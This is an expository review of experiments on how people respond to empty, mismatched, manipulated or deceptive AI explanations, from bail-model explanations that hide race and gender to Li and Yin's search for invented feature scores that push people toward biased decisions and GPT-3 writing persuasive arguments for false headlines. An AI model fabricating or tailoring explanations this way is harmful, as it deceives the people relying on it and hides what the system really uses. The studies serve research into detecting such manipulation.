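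The second experiment, in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), used a different task and different people, so its data are independent of the chess results. In three groups of 63, 189 US residents learned to choose the best age to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. An empty explanation was that filing at 70 produced the most benefits in the long run, while an actionable one was that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments.

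| Result on the test | No explanation | Empty | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Average error in filing age, in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both experiments, people who had seen actionable explanations did significantly better than those who had seen empty ones, but ratings of the assistant hardly reflected this. In the pension study, satisfaction with the assistant differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale between the two kinds of explanation. In the chess study, neither satisfaction nor ratings of how well the assistant explained things differed significantly between any of the groups.

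People were no more satisfied with empty explanations than with none. Shymanski and colleagues had predicted that empty explanations would be more satisfying, and according to the chess paper's summary, most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their quality. Neither experiment supports that claim. The effort of reading may be one reason, since the chess software blurred the rest of the screen whenever an explanation appeared. In the pension experiment, people saw their test results before they answered the survey, and those with better results were more satisfied with the practice session. They seem to have judged it by how well they had done rather than by the quality of its explanations.

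The advice was also correct in both experiments, so trusting it was not a mistake, and the empty explanations did not persuade anyone to accept a wrong answer. Participants did not learn anything from them, however.

*Beyond Satisfaction* summarizes mixed results from other researchers. Bingjie Liu found that empty explanations increased trust when readers believed a human had given them, but not when they believed a machine had. If people extend this courtesy mainly to other people, the photocopier result may not apply to software. However, Pias and colleagues found that empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier.

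### Explanations written for a different case

A mismatched explanation contains real information about something else, as when a bank sends one applicant the letter meant for another. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested such explanations on forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity consumption. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations and also judged them in place of human participants, with instructions to respond as someone with a limited background in statistics.

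For each of 60 weeks, these artificial judges saw the forecast, the data behind it, SHAP scores for each feature and figures on the forecasting model's past accuracy. They estimated whether the forecast's error was under 5%, 5–15%, 15–30% or over 30%, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They did this without an explanation, with the explanation for that week, and with one written for another week picked at random.

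| Explanation | Judgements | Correct | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 54 | 0.450 | 3.81 |
| For the right week | 240 | 115 | 0.479 | 3.95 |
| For a different week | 240 | 110 | 0.458 | 3.90 |

Two models judged the same 60 weeks. Each model judged every week once without an explanation, giving 120 judgements, and twice with one, giving 240, because each week had a text by each of two writers. Repeated judgements by the same models on the same weeks do not add independent evidence in the way that judgements by 240 different people would.

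The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant, and the small advantage of having an explanation reversed in another of the paper's experiments. In that experiment, the judges did the same task with the same information as in the first two rows, and their accuracy was 0.417 without an explanation and 0.392 with the right one.

The judges may also have had too little information. The true error was in the 5–15% range for 29 of the 60 weeks, so a judge that always chose that range would have scored 0.483, higher than any score in the table. If the task was close to guesswork, even an excellent explanation might not have helped.

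Confidence rose significantly with the right explanation (p = .002). It also rose with the mismatched one, but the increase was just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .051). Confidence did not differ significantly between the two. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having text raised confidence, whatever its content.

The content of the mismatched explanations could also account for the result. In the published example, three of the six points describe the forecasting model's general record and end by advising the reader that the prediction can reasonably be trusted. That advice would fit any other week. A better test would remove this general reassurance from the mismatched explanations or add it to the condition without an explanation.

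The judges could have spotted the mismatch by comparing the figures in the explanation with the data beside it, but their accuracy and confidence alone are not enough to tell whether they did. People might be less likely than the software judges to notice it, because they check figures less patiently, or more likely, because reading about the wrong week may startle them more.

A further experiment produced the paper's only significant effect on accuracy. The researchers replaced the recent consumption figures with absurd ones, such as extremely low use in winter, and asked the judges whether the resulting forecast was reliable. The judges recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanation and 15% when they saw one. The explanations described how the model had used the absurd figures, in fluent prose that made the result sound sensible, so they were neither empty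 nor mismatched. Lukassen and colleagues accept that this finding, too, needs testing with people.

### When a bad explanation lowers trust

Planted explanations can also make people think less of a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students 40 photographs that a simulated system had labelled as cats or dogs. Some students saw only the labels. Others also saw red boxes around the parts of the picture that had supposedly decided the label. The researchers drew the boxes by hand, either around telling features such as ears and snouts or around background and plain patches of fur. The system labelled 95% of the pictures correctly for half of the students and 70% for the other half.

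The students then looked at 50 new pictures, without labels or boxes, and predicted whether the system would get each one right. Those who had seen meaningless boxes expected significantly more mistakes than those who had seen sensible boxes or none, although all three groups had watched the system perform equally well. When the students estimated the system's accuracy as a percentage, meaningless boxes again lowered the figure compared with no boxes, but sensible boxes did not raise it.

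This is the clearest evidence that people can notice a bad explanation and let it change their judgement. But the students also underestimated a system whose accuracy they had seen for themselves. Nourani and colleagues point out that a box that means nothing to a person may still be faithful to the model, since a model can use a patch of grass to recognise a dog. In that case, the students' caution would be sensible if the system had to work on photographs taken indoors, but not if the new photographs resembled the old ones.

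Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested explanations that sounded plausible but had no connection to any model. Eighty people saw ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, each with its lyrics and a 20-second clip, and guessed whether each had come first or last. They then saw predictions presented as an AI's and could change their answers. The researchers told them that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics, but there was no AI, and the researchers had chosen the predictions so that half were wrong.

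Half of the participants also saw an explanation with each prediction. The researchers had picked a random line of the lyrics, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and had it explain why.

Seven of the 40 people who saw these bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw only predictions. The difference is not significant, and both groups switched in an average of 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The group with explanations had also guessed more accurately before seeing any AI output (70% against 63%), so they had less reason to switch. The result therefore doesn't show that the bogus explanations persuaded people, or that people noticed they were bogus.

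Participants' reports suggest that most of them did not notice the problem with the explanations. Participants who saw explanations gave the AI slightly higher trust ratings, though only 31 people in total completed the trust questionnaire. Of the 23 who commented on the explanations, two called them implausible. Five found them plausible but thought the AI had too little information to predict well, and one noticed that different explanations contradicted each other.

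Some explanations even contained praise for the singer's delivery or the tempo, which an AI with only the lyrics could not have detected. No participant pointed this out. A couple of them listed the melody or the instruments among the things the AI had used, mistaking the clearest sign that the explanations were false for information about how the AI worked.

### What makes a bad explanation noticeable

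Prior knowledge explains much of the difference between these results. Every student in the cat and dog study knew that a snout identifies a dog better than the lawn behind it, so they noticed at once when a box was misplaced. The people learning about pensions had no such knowledge and could not tell which explanations would help them later. Music falls in between, because people have firm opinions about songs but cannot refute the claim that a certain line of the lyrics appeals to voters.

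Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers, 80 for each version of the experiment, to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People know almost nothing useful about this task and do about as well as chance. The model was right about 87% of the time, and showing its answers raised the workers' accuracy by about 21% relative to working unaided. Adding highlighted words to its answers helped about as much as adding a statement that the model was highly accurate.

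The workers could hardly judge whether the right words were highlighted, so they may have taken the highlights as a recommendation to trust the model. They did follow correct answers somewhat more often than incorrect ones. But when Lai and Tan varied the stated accuracy, people trusted the model more when shown a low figure than when shown none. Spillner and colleagues note that this held even for a stated accuracy of 50%, which is no better than chance. The figure therefore raised trust even when it gave workers no reason to trust the model, much as "because I have to make copies" seems to have persuaded people at the photocopier.

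The task also affects whether people look at the explanation. The students who judged cats and dogs had to rate how well each box explained the label, 40 times in a row. Few products ask users to do this, and without being asked, some students might have paid the boxes little attention. In the song contest, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them unwilling to change it whatever the explanation contained. A loan officer who reads the model's recommendation before forming her own view has no earlier answer to hold to.

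Format matters because some faults are visible in a single explanation and others only when explanations are compared. A box around a lawn looks wrong by itself. An empty sentence can also be noticed by itself, but it is phrased like a reason, and someone reading quickly may not read past the "because". A mismatched explanation looks normal until the reader checks it against the case, and only someone who had read several of the song explanations could see that they contradicted each other. A refused applicant usually has only one letter, but she knows her own finances well enough to notice if it describes someone else's.

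Researchers still know little about how much the stakes affect whether users notice a bad explanation. The photocopier experiment suggests that people weigh reasons more carefully when more is at stake, but the AI studies used lunch menus, maths exercises, chess puzzles and old songs. Even the pension decisions concerned imaginary people, with a small bonus for accuracy. Eiband and colleagues suggest repeating their study with high-risk decisions, such as those in medicine. Stakes can also differ between people reading the same explanation. An applicant who needs a loan has a strong motive to read the refusal closely, while a loan officer who handles a hundred files a day may have less.

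An applicant who read a refusal letter carefully would notice if it explained nothing, but might not notice if it gave an invented reason. The people in the song contest missed the clue even though the researchers had told them which data the AI had, and refused applicants seldom know that much about the bank's model.

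## What users did when a model's explanations were altered or wrong

An explanation designed to win trust should be harder to detect than an empty or random one. Researchers have tested this by deliberately altering explanations or attaching wrong reasons to an AI's advice, then recording what people did.

### Hiding race from law students

Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students who knew at least something about how US courts decide bail. The students first marked which of 37 facts about defendants a model should use and which it should leave out. They most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built the bail model described earlier, which used the first two and left out the last two. It predicted correctly for 83% of the defendants whose records were set aside for testing.

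The model was a short set of if-then rules, so the researchers could show it to some students and find out whether they would trust it once they understood it. They randomly assigned 41 students to see either the model or one of three explanations of it. Each student was then asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it, and answered yes or no.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
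|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

The explanations matched the model's predictions almost equally well, so fidelity can hardly explain the differences in trust. In their written reasons, the students mostly cited whether the explanations mentioned race and gender. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw no mention of race or gender still trusted the model.

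The groups were very small. The first three percentages fit one student out of 11, one out of 10 and seven out of 10, which leaves 10 students for the last group. But no number of students out of 10 makes 88%, so at least one of the published figures must be slightly off. The main result still holds, because a gap as large as the one between the first and last groups would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such experiments. The gap between 70% and 88% is about two students and could easily be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that hiding race and gender increased trust, but very weak evidence that adding approved features increased it further.

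The yes-or-no question also gave students no way to say they would deploy the model only after a separate test for racial bias. The researchers had tailored the explanations to preferences the same students had just expressed. The survey may have made race and gender more prominent in their minds than they would be for a court official reading about the model for the first time.

The students who trusted the model did so reasonably, because neither the ordinary-looking rules they saw nor the 98% fidelity indicated that it used race. This is consistent with Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof about perfect fidelity. When race and gender did appear in the rules, nine out of ten students rejected the model. This supports part of the case for explanations, because people acted sensibly on a prohibited feature once they could see it.

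The six remaining students explored the model interactively. They could ask how it treated defendants of different races and genders, and the software would show rules organised by those features. One of the six trusted the model. This is close to the 9.1% who trusted it after seeing its actual rules, but with only six students, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to 64%. These students had already named race as a feature to exclude, so they knew what to ask. Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog-breed models suggests that people without such a suspicion would get less from the same tool. The tool's answers also have to be accurate, and a company that wanted to hide its use of race could remove the option to ask about it.

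### False labels on film reviews

*Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants, unlike the law students, had everything they needed to detect the deception. A neural network labelled film reviews as positive or negative with 87% accuracy. Participants saw the full review, the label, and Grad-CAM highlights marking the words that supported the label.

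For some reviews, the researchers reversed the label. The paper describes this condition inconsistently, but its published example shows a favourable review labelled "negative", with highlights that support that label. Most reviews contain something that can support the wrong label; in this one, the reviewer enjoyed the film but thought one actor was "grossly miscast".

Schneider and colleagues recruited 200 online workers, who each rated 25 labels from 1 (strongly disagree that the label is correct) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers removed people who spent less than five seconds per question or gave the same answer every time, which left 140. Average agreement was 3.74 for the honest labels and 3.58 for the reversed ones.

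The difference is statistically significant (p = .008) but tiny. If everyone had read the reviews carefully and used the ends of the scale, the honest labels would have averaged about 4.5 and the reversed ones about 1.5. Schneider and colleagues conclude that altered explanations often fool most people, although people can detect them collectively. Here "collectively" means that averaging thousands of answers reveals a slight drop in agreement, which would not help one person looking at one label. The researchers had more success training software to find the alterations.

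The experiment shows that people accepted false labels, but it can't show that the highlights persuaded them, because no group saw reversed labels without highlights. The workers may have skimmed, since the researchers had to discard 60 of the 200, and the rest needed to spend only five seconds on each question. The review in the published example has more than 100 words, too many to read in that time.

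### Searching for the explanation that changes a decision

Lakkaraju and Bastani used a survey to find out which features would win trust. Li and Yin (2024) automated that work in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Their method learns from data how people react to explanations, then searches for the explanation most likely to produce the decision an attacker wants.

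The researchers had 272 people make 15 decisions each with help from an AI. Participants saw the case, the AI's recommendation, and a score for how much each feature had supposedly counted toward it. The scores came from LIME, from SHAP, or from altered versions in which the researchers had randomly deleted or exaggerated some scores. The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict people's decisions from what they had seen. Its inputs included each feature multiplied by its score, to reflect the extra attention people may give to high-scoring features. The network predicted 65% to 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task.

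The attacker next chooses a target decision, such as "this defendant will reoffend". The search starts from random scores and adjusts them in small steps to minimise

L(H(x, m, e′), t) subject to sign(Σ e′ᵢ) = sign(m)

Here x is the case, m is the AI's recommendation (1 or −1), e′ is the set of invented scores and t is the target decision. H is the network's prediction of what the person will decide, and L is the penalty for missing the target. The condition on the right requires the sum of the invented scores to support the AI's real recommendation, so that the explanation does not openly contradict it.

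For example, an AI might predict that a defendant will not reoffend, while the attacker wants the official to decide that he will. The search could choose scores of −0.5 for his age, −0.4 for the current charge and +0.8 for his earlier crimes. These add up to −0.1, which still supports the AI's prediction, but the largest score draws the official's attention to the defendant's criminal record.

The search never queries the AI model. Its scores begin as random numbers, and their only link to the model is the overall direction of the recommendation. The attacks on LIME and SHAP need control of the model, the input or the comparison data, whereas this one needs records of what people saw and what they decided. Any company that runs a decision tool could routinely collect such records, so Li and Yin argue for keeping them secure.

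The researchers tested harmful targets on 310 people and helpful ones on 276, and compared these participants with 603 people who saw unaltered LIME or SHAP scores. The harmful targets were meant to make people's decisions unfair to one group. For the helpful targets, the researchers estimated the right answer by combining people's independent judgements with the AI's recommendation, then searched for scores that would lead people to that answer.

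| Question (AI's accuracy) | Harmful target | Effect of harmful explanations | Effect of helpful explanations on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? (76%) | Yes for men, no for women | Wider gap in false positives (p < .05) | Higher |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? (62%) | Yes if black, no if white | Wider gap in false positives (p < .05) | Higher |
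| Is this text biased? (79%) | Yes if it leans Democratic, no if Republican | Wider gap in false negatives (p < .01) | Higher |
| Is this text toxic? (86%) | Yes if it targets white people, no if it targets black people | Wider gap in false positives, not quite significant (p < .1) | No significant change |

In the second task, a false positive is a defendant whom participants expected to reoffend but who did not. A wider gap means that this mistake fell more unequally on black and white defendants. Li and Yin measured gaps in both false positives and false negatives, which makes eight combinations of task and measure. The attack worked unevenly, with three of the eight reaching the usual threshold for significance. The paper describes participants as "easily influenced", which is a stronger claim than its reported statistics support, because the main text gives significance levels and leaves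 the size of the effects to charts.

The helpful explanations improved accuracy in three tasks. In the fourth, people who saw LIME or SHAP were already right more than 80% of the time, so they had less room to improve. This comparison is weaker than the one for harmful targets because the researchers recruited the people who saw helpful explanations in a separate round, instead of randomly assigning everyone at once.

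Invented scores that contained no information about the model led to better decisions than standard methods designed to explain it. Jacovi and Goldberg had imagined a system like this, whose highlights were useful but unrelated to its reasoning. A bank that judged explanations only by the quality of its officers' decisions might well choose the invented scores, and rejected applicants would then receive reasons that did not come from the model.

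Li and Yin inferred from participants' ratings whether they had noticed anything odd about the explanations. They did not ask directly, so there is no count of how many people noticed. Participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on qualities such as transparency, usefulness and fit with their own thinking, and generally rated explanations with invented scores about as highly as those from LIME and SHAP. In the toxicity task, however, people who saw the harmful explanations trusted the AI less than people who saw LIME explanations. Being able to read the text for themselves may have helped them notice a problem.

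Similar average ratings are weak evidence that nobody noticed the invented scores, because a few suspicious participants would barely change an average. The analysis also adjusted for participants' trust in AI, which they seem to have reported after seeing the explanations, and this could have removed part of any difference. Real LIME and SHAP scores may also seem as arbitrary to a layperson as invented ones. The safest conclusion is that participants could not tell invented scores from real ones well enough for it to show in their ratings.

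### Wrong reasons for right answers

Ordinary software mistakes can also make an explanation wrong, even when the AI's advice is right. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) studied this with 136 people who identified birds in photographs. They counted an explanation as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, whether or not it reflected how the AI had reached that answer.

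Each participant saw 12 birds. For each bird, they first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer and had to click to open its explanation, which was either a sentence or three similar photographs. The AI's answer and explanation were both right for three birds and both wrong for another three. For the other six, only one of the two was right. In one case, the AI correctly named a Cerulean Warbler but said it had a grey head, which the species does not have.

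Morrison and colleagues measured reliance in two parts:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept their own answer.

If a user at first misidentifies ten birds that the AI identifies correctly, then switches to the AI's answer on six, her relative AI reliance is 60%. An explanation that only makes people agree with the AI more often raises this share, but it lowers their relative self-reliance, which is how often they keep a correct initial answer when the AI is wrong.

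The researchers found that imperfect explanations and people's expertise both influenced how much people relied on the AI and how accurate their joint decisions were, and that explanations could mislead people. Someone who knows warblers can reject the claim about the grey head at once, while a beginner may take it as a fact about the species. Half the AI's answers in the test were wrong, although the researchers drew the birds from a pool on which it was right 86% of the time. Users who see an AI succeed that often have less reason to check its answers, so errors would be easier to miss in many real products than in this test.

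In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee Warbler for an Orange-crowned Warbler and then showed three photographs of Tennessee Warblers. Morrison and colleagues class this explanation as incorrect because the photographs did not show the species the AI had named. But participants did not see the species names, and the birds in the photographs looked like the one they were identifying, so the incorrect explanation might have reassured them that the AI's wrong answer was right.

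Testing only average performance can miss this kind of harm. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people searched for faults with an AI's help, with or without highlights showing where it had found one. The highlights made no significant difference over all trials (p = .681), but their effect depended strongly on whether the AI's output was right. The experiment included more correct outputs than misplaced highlights, missed faults or false alarms.

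Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) found that misleading explanations influenced people solving logic puzzles, even though the advice itself was accurate. They call this the "XAI (explainable AI) halo effect".

### What people learn from a wrong explanation

A person may also remember a wrong explanation and use it later. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don’t Be Fooled* by having 160 people, in four groups of 40, classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The researchers chose a subject most people know little about, to represent the many times people ask an AI about something unfamiliar.

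Everyone first read a description of the three styles and classified six buildings alone. They then classified twelve more. One group had no help, one saw an AI's answer, one saw the answer with a correct explanation, and one saw the answer with a wrong explanation. The AI's answers were always right. Finally, everyone classified another six buildings alone and described each style in their own words.

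GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The wrong ones pointed to details visible in the photograph but gave features of another style as the reason for the answer. Participants could catch the mistake by comparing the explanation with the description of the style, which they could open at any time by clicking a button, but not by looking at the building alone.

People who had seen wrong explanations were worse at classifying buildings alone and described the styles less accurately. A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human coders. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect. They cite psychological research in which such distortions persisted even after people were corrected. They also cite a medical diagnosis experiment by Vicente and Matute, in which people who had worked with a faulty AI took on its pattern of errors.

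The wrong explanations also lowered people's scores while the AI was still helping them. This is surprising, because anyone who copied its answers would have got all twelve right. So people must have overruled correct advice more often when the explanations were wrong. Some may have noticed that the explanations did not fit the style and reasonably concluded that the answers were wrong too.

Noticing a bad explanation is not enough to protect users, because they still have to work out whether the answer is also bad. For example, a trainee loan officer might see that the model's reason for a correct refusal makes no sense and approve a loan that will default. If she accepts the reason instead, she might learn that people with short credit histories do not repay and apply that rule to applicants the model never sees.

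### Why people missed the problem

These experiments mostly measured trust, agreement or accuracy, and did not count the people who thought an explanation looked wrong. They do suggest that people missed the problem for different reasons. The law students did not have the information to discover that the model used race and gender, however careful they were. Many of the film-review raters probably weren't paying enough attention, since the evidence against the label was on the same screen. The people sorting buildings could have seen the evidence with one click, but knew too little about architecture to suspect that they needed it.

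Telling users to read more carefully might have helped the film-review raters, but it would not have helped the law students or a loan applicant whose letter left out the feature that mattered.

The experiments did not study long-term use. Participants in most of them made between 12 and 25 decisions with the AI in a single session, and the law students made one. Someone who works with a system for months might learn that its reasons are unreliable, or might stop reading them. Schneider and colleagues cite research by Papenmeier and colleagues in which a classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the quality of its explanations did, so people might keep trusting a mostly accurate model even if its explanations are bad. Users also learn little from experience if they don't find out whether their decisions were right. A bank, for example, sees which borrowers default but not whether the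 applicants it refused would have repaid.

The participants' answers also had no important consequences. Li and Yin paid $1.20, plus $1 to anyone who got more than 85% right, and Spitzer and colleagues added four pence for each correct building. The law students' decisions to trust a wrong model did not keep any defendant in jail. A real judge would have stronger reasons to be careful and might hear a defence lawyer challenge the prediction, but she would also have less time for each case and perhaps a habit of accepting the score. A study of online workers cannot measure the size of these influences or their net effect.

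## Persuasive language-model explanations for wrong answers

Unlike a feature score or a heatmap, a language model's explanation can contain an argument for a wrong answer, written in full sentences. To measure the argument's harm, researchers have to separate its effect from that of the wrong answer.

### What an argument adds to a wrong answer

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 1,192 US citizens. Each person rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating they saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their rating. About half of the participants saw only a label, such as "This is FALSE", and the rest also saw a reason.

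GPT-3, an OpenAI language model now several generations old, wrote the explanations by completing "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". One false headline was that Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions in the US, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". In its deceptive explanation, GPT-3 wrote that the organisation was launching a national bus tour for its "Abortion Without Apology" campaign. The researchers had the model write five honest and five deceptive explanations for each headline and kept the most relevant and least repetitive, so participants saw some of its better explanations.

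The published version, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, concentrates on the headlines but also prints the trivia results. Adding up its regression coefficients gives the average rating in each condition:

| Statement | Right label | Right label and explanation | Wrong label | Wrong label and explanation |
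|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headline | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headline | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False trivia | 2.29 | 2.27 | 3.48 | 3.47 |
| True trivia | 3.81 | 3.90 | 2.43 | 2.25 |

The wrong label changed people's ratings more than the explanation did. It lowered the average rating of true headlines by about one point, and the explanation lowered it by another quarter of a point. The label raised the average rating of false headlines by 0.71 points, and the explanation raised it by another 0.25. With a wrong label alone, people still rated true headlines slightly above false ones, but when an explanation was added, they rated the false ones higher.

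The explanation's effect on true headlines is a quarter of a point, which is the sum of several terms in the regression. The paper gives a larger figure, 0.72 points, for this effect, but that is only one of the terms.

For trivia, the explanations made no significant difference to the effect of a wrong label. People may have had weaker opinions about trivia than about news, so the label alone was enough to persuade them. At least one trivia item also looks faulty. The published example of a true statement is that an aeroplane's black box is black, but flight recorders are bright orange, as the supposedly deceptive explanation says. If the researchers scored the item that way, they counted people as deceived for believing something true.

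Danry and colleagues also claim that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones. After a deceptive explanation of a true headline, people changed their rating by an average of 0.94 points, compared with 0.54 after an honest one. For false headlines, the figures were 0.68 and 0.39. The researchers registered their main analysis before the experiment, but not this comparison.

The comparison is also biased towards deceptive explanations, because someone who already rates a true headline 4 can raise the rating by only one point after an honest explanation but can lower it by three after a deceptive one. Honest explanations often support what people already believe, so a small change in rating doesn't mean the explanations were unconvincing. The experiment better supports a narrower claim, that an argument can make a wrong verdict on a news headline somewhat more convincing.

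### Trust in right and wrong answers

Fan and colleagues studied a stronger language model and a wider range of subjects. They had 205 people read 40 multiple-choice exam questions each, with an AI's answer and a short explanation written by Llama 3.3, a model from Meta. The answer was wrong for 30 of the 40 questions. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they mainly based it on.

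In about 65% of cases, people said they had relied on the explanation. In those cases, their trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on a persuasive explanation cannot tell when the answer is wrong.

The difference of 0.06 points is not statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that trust was equal. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.16, so the true difference is probably small on a seven-point scale. The interval should be somewhat wider, because the analysis treats 40 ratings by one person as if they came from 40 people.

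A more serious problem is that people named the basis of their trust after seeing the answer. A participant who knows enough chemistry to spot a wrong answer will probably say that she relied on her knowledge, so her low rating will drop out of the comparison between 4.53 and 4.59. The remaining cases are those in which people were least likely to have caught the error. Across all cases, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones, a significant difference. The "nearly identical" trust reported in the paper's summary therefore applies to only part of the data.

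The experiment also varied the answers and the explanations together, since every answer, right or wrong, came with an argument for it. Without a group that saw the answers alone, the comparison cannot show how much trust the explanations created. Danry and colleagues included such a group in their experiment and found that the label had a larger effect than the argument.

The explanations were also more persuasive than a random sample of a model's mistakes would be. Other language models rated how trustworthy each explanation seemed, and the researchers discarded the lowest-rated ones after a manual review. An attacker could do the same, so the filter suits a study of deliberate manipulation, but the results may overstate how convincing a chatbot's ordinary errors are.

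Finally, the researchers measured only self-reported trust and did not ask participants which answer they would choose themselves. An average of 4.5 is barely above the middle of the scale, and a loan officer with that much trust in a recommendation might still check the file again.

### Which arguments convince people

Fan and colleagues varied the explanations' type of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Citations and statistics earned more trust than a plain conceptual explanation in nearly every subject, and mathematical proofs did about as well in mathematics and logic. A neutral tone generally earned more trust than flattery or sympathy, though tone mattered less in business and politics. The researchers conclude that the most dangerous explanations read like expert communication.

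Of the 126 combinations of the four features, the highest-scoring used step-by-step reasoning, citations or statistics, a neutral tone and visual emphasis. Wrong answers explained this way scored 0.91 points higher than right answers with the comparison explanations. But each combination received only about 49 ratings, so some would score near the top by luck.

The ranking supports the finding about citations better than the one about tone. Explanations with citations or statistics ranked first and second, and none were among the ten worst. A neutral tone appeared in six of the ten best combinations but also in six of the ten worst. The evidence for the finding about tone comes from the averages within each subject.

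An argument can also fail because its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if the verdict must be true whenever the explanation is true. The argument about the bus tour looks invalid by that definition, since an organisation could launch a tour without announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza". To classify each explanation, the researchers broke it into premises and conclusions.

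False headlines received an average rating of about 2.58 when the deceptive explanation was valid and 2.35 when it was invalid. A wrong label with no explanation produced a rating of 2.39, so invalid explanations seem to have added nothing to the label's effect. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. This may be because people need a valid argument to accept a false claim, while a reason for doubt is enough for them to reject a true one.

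Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. Their results give limited support to this idea, because the experiment used 28 headlines, and probably only about seven of the deceptive explanations were both invalid and about a false headline. Participants also took a cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people resist an answer that is obvious but wrong. Their scores had no significant effect on how far the explanations misled them.

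Checking whether an argument is valid also doesn't show whether its premises are true. "Everyone with less than two years in a job defaults, and she has been in hers for 18 months" is a valid argument for refusing the loan. The officer can reject the argument only if she knows that its first premise is false.

### When readers cannot check the answer

Knowledge of the subject helped most in Fan and colleagues' experiment. On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones, but on hard questions it was 0.20 points higher for wrong answers. People also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine (5.10, versus 4.76 for right ones) and in business, while in mathematics they trusted wrong answers about a point less.

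The exam questions may partly explain the reversal. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting, so someone who doesn't know the subject may find a wrong option more believable than the right one, even without an explanation. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the persuasiveness of the explanations.

Older participants distinguished right from wrong answers better than younger ones. The gap in trust between right and wrong answers was 1.07 points among people aged 65 and over, a small group, and 0.14 among those aged 18 to 24. Fan and colleagues also count people with strong initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable. These people's trust differed more between right and wrong answers (5.78 against 4.61) than the average participant's did, but they still gave wrong answers fairly high ratings. If they acted on anything they rated above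 4, noticing the difference would not protect them.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose readers who could follow an explanation but would struggle to check the answer. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person saw eight problems, four of them with wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1, and judged whether each answer was right. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

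The researchers assigned about 25 people to each of five versions. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning text or a summary of it. Another group saw an argument for the answer that a second model had written afterwards. The last group saw arguments both for and against the answer. The main measure was

false trust = wrong answers judged right / all answers judged right

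For example, people who saw the one-sided argument accepted 132 answers, of which 58 were wrong, so their false trust was 43.9%.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
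| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues write that reasoning text and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. But in their own table, the group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust. In a footnote, they attribute this to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but they chose participants for that limited knowledge, and the other groups had it too.

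The table supports a weaker version of their warning. The one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers (58.0% compared with 54.2%), but false trust still fell because they also accepted many more right answers.

People who read the full reasoning text accepted 75.0% of right answers, compared with 60.4% for people who saw only the answer. The two groups accepted almost exactly the same share of wrong answers. The text therefore seems to have contained some useful information, although Palod and colleagues call it "persuasive but not informative".

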